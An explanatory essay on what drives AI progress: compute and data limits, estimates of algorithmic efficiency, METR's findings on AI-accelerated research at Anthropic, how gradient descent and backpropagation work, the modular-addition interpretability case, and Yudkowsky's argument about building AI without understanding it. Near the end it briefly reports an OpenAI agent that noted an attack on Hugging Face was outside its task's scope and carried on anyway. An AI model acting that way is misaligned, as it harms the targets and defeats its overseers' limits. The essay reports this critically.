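Data and hardware now limit a compute-optimal, three-month pretraining run at one site to about the same amount of compute. A hundred trillion tokens of filtered text, used once, are enough for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a site the size of Colossus 2 could perform about that many in three months. If four passes over the text were as good as four times as much new text, the data limit would rise to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, while the largest site planned for the start of 2028 would allow only about 10^28. On these assumptions, hardware is the tighter limit, and power is probably the main constraint on hardware. Data would be the tighter limit if filtering had to be much stricter or if repetition harmed large models more than small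 experiments suggest.

RL makes text even less of a constraint, because it needs tasks with reliable verifiers instead. Chips also need to communicate less while generating attempts, since the attempts are independent. But long attempts are slow. At 100 tokens a second, a million-token attempt takes nearly three hours, so a three-month run can complete fewer than 800 rounds of such attempts. Developers can avoid part of the delay by continuing to train while the slowest attempts finish.

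Running a finished model needs no new training text, and requests from different users can go to different sites. But it needs chips and power, and chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training. As developers move compute from pretraining to RL and inference, they are therefore limited less by the supply of human text and more by the supply of hardware.

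## How much progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

Developers improve models by using more compute and better methods. To compare the two, researchers express the gain from a better method as an equivalent increase in compute. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10^24, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, because the old one needs five times as much compute.

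*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function f(C). Training with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of the old method with C FLOP. Many estimates use a single number for f, which is right only if the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large runs.

Compute and methods are hard to separate because both have grown together. Suppose a model from 2022 took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a better one from 2024 used 25 times as much compute and newer methods. Any split of the improvement between compute and methods would be consistent with their two scores. To narrow the possibilities, researchers need models that break the pattern, such as a small model released late or a large one released early. These are scarce, since few developers spend a frontier budget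 on an outdated method. Researchers can instead train models with old methods today, but they can afford to do this only at a small scale.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models in 2024. They concluded that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew about 10 million times. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 38% of the combined growth. But Whitfill argued in 2025 that the correlation between compute and efficiency may have inflated the efficiency estimate about tenfold, which would lower the share to 32%.

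### The evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + model,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The period term covers methods that the whole field shares and takes one value for each of three release periods. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever a company does better in all its models. The last term is whatever remains for the individual model.

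Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds. The individual models accounted for 47%, the largest share.

Part of that 47% comes from how Mertens and colleagues counted compute. Most of the models are open, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the 770 entries come from 211 base models. For a fine-tuned version, they generally used the number of tokens that went into training the base model. Two versions of one base model counted this way have the same compute, so compute can't explain any difference between them.

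Compute explains progress at the frontier much better. The best model's score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, which is 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so compute adds 2.9. Shared methods add about 0.7, as much as multiplying compute by 10^0.88, so their compute-equivalent gain is about 7.5.

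The last column of this table shows where Llama 2's score would end up if only one thing changed.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Resulting score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 | 89% |
| Methods shared by the field | +0.7 | 47% |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | 37% |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 11% |
| Actual change | +2.5 | 85% |

Mertens and colleagues also calculate how much of each model's performance is due to compute, and get 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. This is the source of their headline figure of 80 to 90% at the frontier. The measure is awkward because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on the amount of compute they start counting from. The changes in the table don't depend on that starting point.

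### How firm is the frontier result?

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, including about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was the largest training run Epoch knew of more than a year after GPT-4.5's release. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, training compute rose at most 630-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, adding at most 2.2 to the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute was the main source of progress.

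Llama 2 70B is also a doubtful starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, and by Epoch AI's estimates it took about 25 times as much compute. Going from GPT-4 to a model with Grok 4's compute is another 25-fold increase, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds. If the comparison started from GPT-4, compute would still have contributed more than shared methods, but its share of the two combined would be about 60% instead of 80%.

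The estimated 7.5-fold gain from shared methods depends heavily on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a 2.2-fold gain. For the larger half of those models, they imply a 51-fold gain, and a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. The main estimate also places all the shared progress before mid-2024, which is hard to believe.

Compute matters more on MMLU-Pro than it would on some other tests. On MATH Level 5, shared methods produced an 11-fold gain, although compute still accounted for 73% of the best model's performance. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute used at inference. Including those models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but compute remained the larger factor. The data end in March 2025, so the study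 covers little of the period in which developers expanded RL.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The least training compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the drop. Some of the drop may reflect compute used elsewhere, because Mertens and colleagues count teacher models, whose outputs a smaller model learns from, as part of a developer's "secret sauce".

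### Methods that need scale

In their equation, a better method has the same value at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in experiments. The two papers come from the same MIT group and share an author, Neil Thompson, so they aren't fully independent.

To find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, in which a researcher removes one component of a system and measures how much worse it gets. The components included activation functions (the small non-linear adjustment in each unit), the way the network encodes word order, and the optimiser, which turns the calculated directions into parameter updates. Most contributed less than a twofold gain.

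The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together, including the switch to transformers, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding generous figures from other research for tokenisers, datasets and mixture of experts (designs that send each token through only part of the network) raised the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

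The experiments so far used very little compute. To look for gains that grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer's arrival in 2017, also of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

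This happens when two designs follow power laws with different exponents. If the transformer's excess loss falls as C^(−α) and the LSTM's as C^(−β), the compute-equivalent gain grows as

C^(1 − β/α).

Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.093 for their transformers. Combined with the two measurements, this implies an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM. The gain therefore grows roughly as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

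They found no such growth for the other changes they tested. An early transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate. The second change whose benefit grows with scale was the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data, which they calculated from the published laws. Extrapolating to a typical large budget in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they get these gains over an LSTM:

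| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. That total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, better tokenisers or many small improvements might explain the difference.

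The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 10^17 FLOP, so extrapolating to the 2023 budget means extending the results to about 130,000 times more compute. Over that range, a gain that grows as C^0.28 rises about 27-fold. If 0.28, the difference between the exponents, were a quarter smaller, the gain would rise only 12-fold, and if it were a quarter larger, 62-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still made up most of the gain under errors of this size.

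The study may also overstate the gap between transformers and LSTMs, because researchers have spent years finding good training settings for large transformers and have hardly tried to do the same for LSTMs. It includes no experiments on datasets and covers no inventions after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

If the result holds, some of the progress can't be credited separately to compute or methods. Changing the method gives about an 8-fold gain when compute is low but a several-hundred-fold gain at 2023 budgets, and the difference required both the transformer and the extra compute. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the value of compute, but their data start five years after the transformer appeared, so they couldn't have seen its effect.

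### Measuring against an old method or a recent one

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

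Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this inflates the figures that companies use. He wants to know whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In many models of that process, the answer depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If r is above a threshold, each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to accelerate, and if it is below, progress slows down. The estimate of r is too high if part of the measured efficiency came from growing training runs, because that part would largely disappear once compute stopped growing.

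In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a company that trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

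In this example, the usual calculation overstates the growth in efficiency by about 30% on a logarithmic scale. The error is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. A comparison with LSTMs spans a period when compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so far more of the apparent progress can come from scale. Davidson concludes that the bias is small if companies measure every few months against recent methods. He guesses that they do, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

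### A better model with less training compute

GPT-5 is the clearest example at the frontier of better methods making up for less training compute. It outperformed GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. If it used half as much, for example, its methods had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2 over GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 may have been an easy model to beat. With the coefficients and compute estimate that Mertens and colleagues use, it scored about as well as a typical OpenAI model of its period would have with a quarter of the compute. Either it used its compute poorly or the estimate is too high.

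GPT-5's advantage came largely from post-training, including RL for reasoning. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Ho and Berg (cited by Gundlach and colleagues) estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models also cost much more to run, so some of the compute saved in training is offset by the extra compute needed to use them.

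Expanding RL also required unusually little extra compute while RL made up a small share of the training total. That advantage shrinks as its share grows, which fits Epoch's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger training budgets. The case refutes the claim that every advance at the frontier needs more training compute, but it is weak evidence about the long-run average.

### Anthropic's faster year

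METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) poses a broader challenge. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, including training compute and scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

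METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Compute can still matter at Anthropic. If it keeps growing at the old rate, it can keep producing the old amount of progress, and METR's finding concerns the progress beyond that. Suppose compute accounted for 80% of earlier progress and still contributes the same amount each year. Its share is now 42%, and everything else contributes 5.5 times as much as before. If its earlier share was 60%, its share is now 32%, and everything else contributes 3.25 times as much. A larger earlier share for compute therefore implies a larger recent improvement in methods.

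METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 times or 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent year look faster by comparison. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

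dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from a new model family wouldn't repeat every year, so in that case the lasting acceleration would be smaller than 1.9.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong page begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic had a similar break in late 2025. Perhaps the same speed-up from large-scale RL simply arrived later there. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because coding agents weren't good enough at the time.

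METR partly allows for this, saying other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Its case for AI assistance as the main cause by October 2026 relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The next year or two should help settle the question. If RL gave Anthropic a one-time increase in its rate of progress, that rate should stay about the same, but if AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, it should keep rising.

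### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's estimates have moved towards METR's. In the system card it published with Opus 5.5 in September, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's reports for understating the change. In May, METR (2026) said the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.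 It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements about whether that threshold has been met. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says, with uncertainty, that the model hasn't met it. A stock-market filing the next day says that Anthropic has, based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a forecast.

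METR's central figures fall just short of that threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. The margin of error easily includes 2, and in a comment that thezvi quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that was preparing to sell shares.

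### Compute for experiments

Developers also need compute to find better methods, because they test ideas in many runs besides the one that produces a model for release. If some methods help only at scale, developers would miss the benefits in small tests, and limits on compute would slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even look harmful in a small model but help a large one.

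How much they would slow it depends on whether research labour, human or AI, can replace experimental compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple formula for research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where K is experimental compute and L is labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL). Suppose both start at 1 and only labour grows:

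| σ | Output with 12 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.0 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the output of a fixed stock of chips, but if σ is 2, they could increase it almost without limit.

People who expect a high σ argue that good researchers get more from each experiment by choosing more informative tests, catching mistakes before a run starts, and predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Those who expect a low σ reply that nobody can know whether an idea works at full scale without testing it near that scale.

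Spending patterns don't settle how easily compute can replace researchers' labour, because the answer depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in experiments near frontier scale. Suppose companies devote a growing share of their research budgets to compute. A FLOP has become cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so if compute is measured in FLOP, the growing share suggests that compute and labour replace each other easily. But an experiment near frontier scale has become far more expensive, because frontier runs have grown so quickly. If compute is measured in those experiments, the growing share suggests that labour is a poor replacement for it.

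Another reply is that better software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed for a test, the same chips can run twice as many tests, so both K and L grow. This reply holds if researchers can learn what they need from tests at a fixed level of performance, but it fails if they have to test at the full size of the largest runs, since a fixed number of chips can complete only so many of those, however efficient the method.

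METR saw no evidence that experimental compute would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Naam cites OpenAI figures in which token use grew far faster than the number of experiments, which suggests a tighter compute limit at OpenAI.

Another hint comes from informal polls at Anthropic. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With σ at 0.5, 12 times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, close to the measured acceleration. If that were the whole explanation, more AI assistance would add almost nothing unless the company also got more experimental compute. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If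 the true productivity gain were three- or fourfold, σ could be 1, and more AI assistance could keep raising output even without more compute.

The AI systems that assist with research also run on chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that doesn't show how much compute the company used to run AI agents and test their ideas. A developer that replaces researchers' hours with agents uses inference compute to develop better methods.

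## How can training produce intelligence that nobody designed or understands?

A better method of training a network's parameters, whether a person or an AI agent finds it, doesn't explain what the finished parameters do. Training works without that knowledge because its central procedure, gradient descent, needs only a measure of error and a way to calculate how the error changes with each parameter.

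### One parameter

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying a ride's length in kilometres by a single parameter, w. It is trained on one 2 km ride that cost €6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)².

Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1. The model predicts €2, which is €4 too low, so the loss is 16. To find the slope, the program could raise w to 1.001 and calculate the loss again. It falls by about 0.016, which is 16 times the change in w, so the slope is −16. (Calculus gives the same answer without the trial, since the slope is 4(2w − 6).)

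A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. The program multiplies the slope by the learning rate, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Then it repeats the calculation with the new w.

| Steps taken | w | Predicted fare | Loss | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | €2.00 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | €3.60 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | €4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
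| 3 | 2.57 | €5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |
| 10 | 2.99 | €5.98 | 0.0006 | −0.10 |

The steps get smaller because the slope flattens near the lowest loss. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8 and the loss would rise to 31.

A reader can see that w is the price per kilometre, but the program doesn't use that fact. It would do the same arithmetic if the numbers were rainfall and crop yields.

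### Billions of parameters

Now suppose the model multiplies the distance by one parameter, u, and then multiplies the result by another, v. With u = 0.5 and v = 2, the intermediate number is 1 and the predicted fare is again €2. The program finds both slopes by working backwards:

1. The loss changes by 2 × (2 − 6) = −8 for each unit added to the prediction.
2. The prediction is v times the intermediate number, which is 1, so the slope for v is −8 × 1 = −8.
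3. The slope for the intermediate number is −8 times v, or −16.
4. The intermediate number is u times the distance, which is 2, so the slope for u is −16 × 2 = −32.

This is backpropagation, and it works the same way through a hundred layers. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the parameters. Finding them by changing one parameter at a time would take 70 billion extra forward passes for every training step of a model like Chinchilla.

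Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ is the list of all the parameters, ∇L is the list of their slopes and η is the learning rate. For a language model, L is the loss on the next batch of text. Developers usually add refinements, such as adjusting the step size for each parameter, but none of these requires anyone to read or explain a parameter.

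The two-parameter model also shows how parameters can become hard to interpret. With small steps, training settles at about u = 1.3 and v = 2.3. From another starting point, it would settle on a different pair whose product is also 3. The price per kilometre is now the product, so it can't be read from either parameter alone. In a large network, a useful quantity can depend on thousands of parameters, each of which also contributes to many other quantities.

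Gradient descent isn't generally guaranteed to succeed with networks like these. The slopes show only the effects of small changes to the network's settings, so training could in principle stop at a poor solution when very different settings would work better. Simon and colleagues say that neural networks learn and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. Developers rely on gradient descent mainly because it has worked.

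### What developers know and don't know

A developer chooses the architecture (the general form of the network), the data, the loss and the rule for updating the parameters. During training, the developer can record every parameter, every slope and every number that one unit passes to another, along with the loss curve and any test results. All of this is visible, and Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque.

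The developer usually has no description of the algorithm that the parameters carry out. A model might add two numbers by carrying digits, by looking up stored sums, or by a method nobody has thought of, and a correct answer doesn't show which. Amodei admits in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another.

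Modern networks are hard to understand in large part because of their size. According to *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers in the 1980s sometimes found the fault in a malfunctioning network by printing out all its weights and studying them. At 500 numbers to a page, Chinchilla's parameters would fill 140 million pages.

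Developers therefore learn about a model mostly by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This was still true when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers can't design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software. "You're sort of growing it", he said.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected that people could train an intelligent machine without fully understanding how it worked. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a human in conversation, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead. He wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted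 this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing also gave an example of how little outside tests can reveal. He had written a program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried. Turing could read his own program. A language model's developers can read its parameters, but that doesn't yet give them an equivalent program that people can follow.

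### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers can sometimes work out the algorithm after training. The best-known case is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 the count starts again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37 instead of 150.

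There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the training data contained 30% of them with their answers. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and, going by its published dimensions, about 230,000 parameters. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, the kind of late jump that researchers call grokking.

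Nobody had given the network a method for adding. The one that Nanda and colleagues found in it turns numbers into angles:

1. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Counting from 0 up to 113 then goes round a circle exactly k times and ends where it began, so 150 and 37 have the same position.

2. Its middle layers combine the two inputs, a and b, to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They use these identities:

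   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output layer in effect turns the angle back by wc and calculates

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

   This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

4. The network does this for several values of k, called frequencies, and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

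The main network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in perfect arithmetic, but the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the frequency k = 14 gives a score of 1 to the right answer, 37, and 0.998 to a wrong answer, 45. The other four frequencies give 45 scores of −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

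### How the researchers checked the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's numbers. The table that represents the inputs had significant weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later layers made much use of only five of those six, so a pattern in the parameters isn't enough evidence by itself, because a network can contain a pattern that it hardly uses.

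They then compared the calculation inside the network with the identities. For k = 14, one combination of neurons came out as approximately

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network scores 113 possible answers for each of 12,769 pairs. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores, which number about 1.4 million.

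The strongest evidence came from altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slight noise. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. When they instead removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

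Knowing the algorithm, they could also follow how it developed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually took shape, although the ordinary loss on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the next stage, as the network lost its memorised answers, so test results alone would not have revealed the previous 8,000 or so passes of steady change.

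Weight decay, which pushes parameters towards small values, seems to have driven the change. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, and the networks never switched to it without weight decay or a similar constraint. This is a tiny but real example of a general method replacing memorising, as Branwen suggested might happen in large language models. The cause is different, though, because this network had enough room to memorise all its training pairs.

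A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. A successful explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another trained on it, although the paper also looks for a more abstract algorithm that the different mechanisms share.

Modular multiplication remained poorly understood for longer. Networks learned it too, but researchers found a confusing mixture of all frequencies inside them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this confusion arose because researchers used the wrong mathematical tool. With the right one, they can see that the networks use exponents to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is also 5 modulo 7.

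Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks. Chinchilla has about 300,000 times as many parameters as the network they analyzed, and no short formula defines the right answer to most of the questions people ask it. Their analysis doesn't show whether researchers can do anything similar with models of that size.

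### Yudkowsky's case against building without understanding

Gradient descent seems to directly answer an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He describes a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't make a network work better. When the man said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, and that people had to find a way to build AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky objected that even if they could, they wouldn't be able to predict that the outcome would be good.

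The essay lists five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and copy it part by part.
5. Evolve an AI with an enormous amount of computing power.

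Yudkowsky conceded that the last two would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that people imagined hitting the problem "with a really big rock", such as a certain amount of computing or money, but couldn't explain how that would lead to intelligence. He compared them to alchemists, who had recipes but didn't understand chemistry, and so had no right to expect gold. He argued that understanding chemistry later made the work much easier and gave scientists a better idea of what was possible.

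Robin Hanson, an economist who was debating him, replied that some systems are just "a mass of details" and that great insights into AI had been rare. But Hanson had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He thought an AI would have to inherit much of the content that humans had built up. Hanson was right that AI would need this content, but language models get a great deal of it from raw text, so taking it in was easier than he expected.

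*Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, summarized its claim as being that real progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make. One reader disagreed, pointing out that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people didn't understand them. This is a good reply to the summary but a weaker one to the essay, which had accepted that people could succeed without understanding.

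Later models refute part of the essay. Yudkowsky left the first proposal off his list of methods that would eventually work, but it is the closest to what developers have done. Still, the neural network algorithms of 2008 would probably not have been enough, even on a much faster computer. Researchers needed better designs such as the transformer, which they found by learning how to train networks, without first having to explain intelligence.

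His rule that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified also proved too strong. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models without being able to explain how any of them worked internally. A reliable pattern in measurements can justify an expectation even when nobody knows the mechanism. The alchemists had no such pattern, because their small batches of lead never turned partly into gold.

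He is right that not understanding a network doesn't improve it. But a method that doesn't require understanding can solve problems that no programmer knows how to solve by hand, which is probably what the man in the conversation found so impressive.

Yudkowsky's objection that builders can't predict outcomes is about control, so greater capability can't refute it. If anything, recent events support it. An OpenAI agent involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then went ahead, according to Axios. But Yudkowsky overstated this point too when he said that builders couldn't predict any kind of positive outcome, because tests give developers good evidence about how a model will behave in similar conditions.

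The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still holds that intelligence is probably understandable. It argues that working AIs "work for reasons", because their performance is too consistent to be chance. The modular addition network supports this, since it was already working by a definite method before people discovered what that method was.

### Evolution, breeding and steam engines

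Evolution is the clearest precedent for intelligence without a designer. It produced brains by keeping what worked, without any understanding of how they work. Turing compared the development of a child machine to this process. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

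Gradient descent is faster for a related reason, though it lacks the experimenter's insight. The slopes show which changes will help but don't explain the weakness. The advantage grows with the number of parameters. In a model with n parameters, a random step typically goes only about 1/√n as far in the best direction as a step of the same length along the slope. For Chinchilla, that is about 1/265,000. So evolution shows that a process without understanding can produce intelligence, but we can infer little from it about how much compute training should need.

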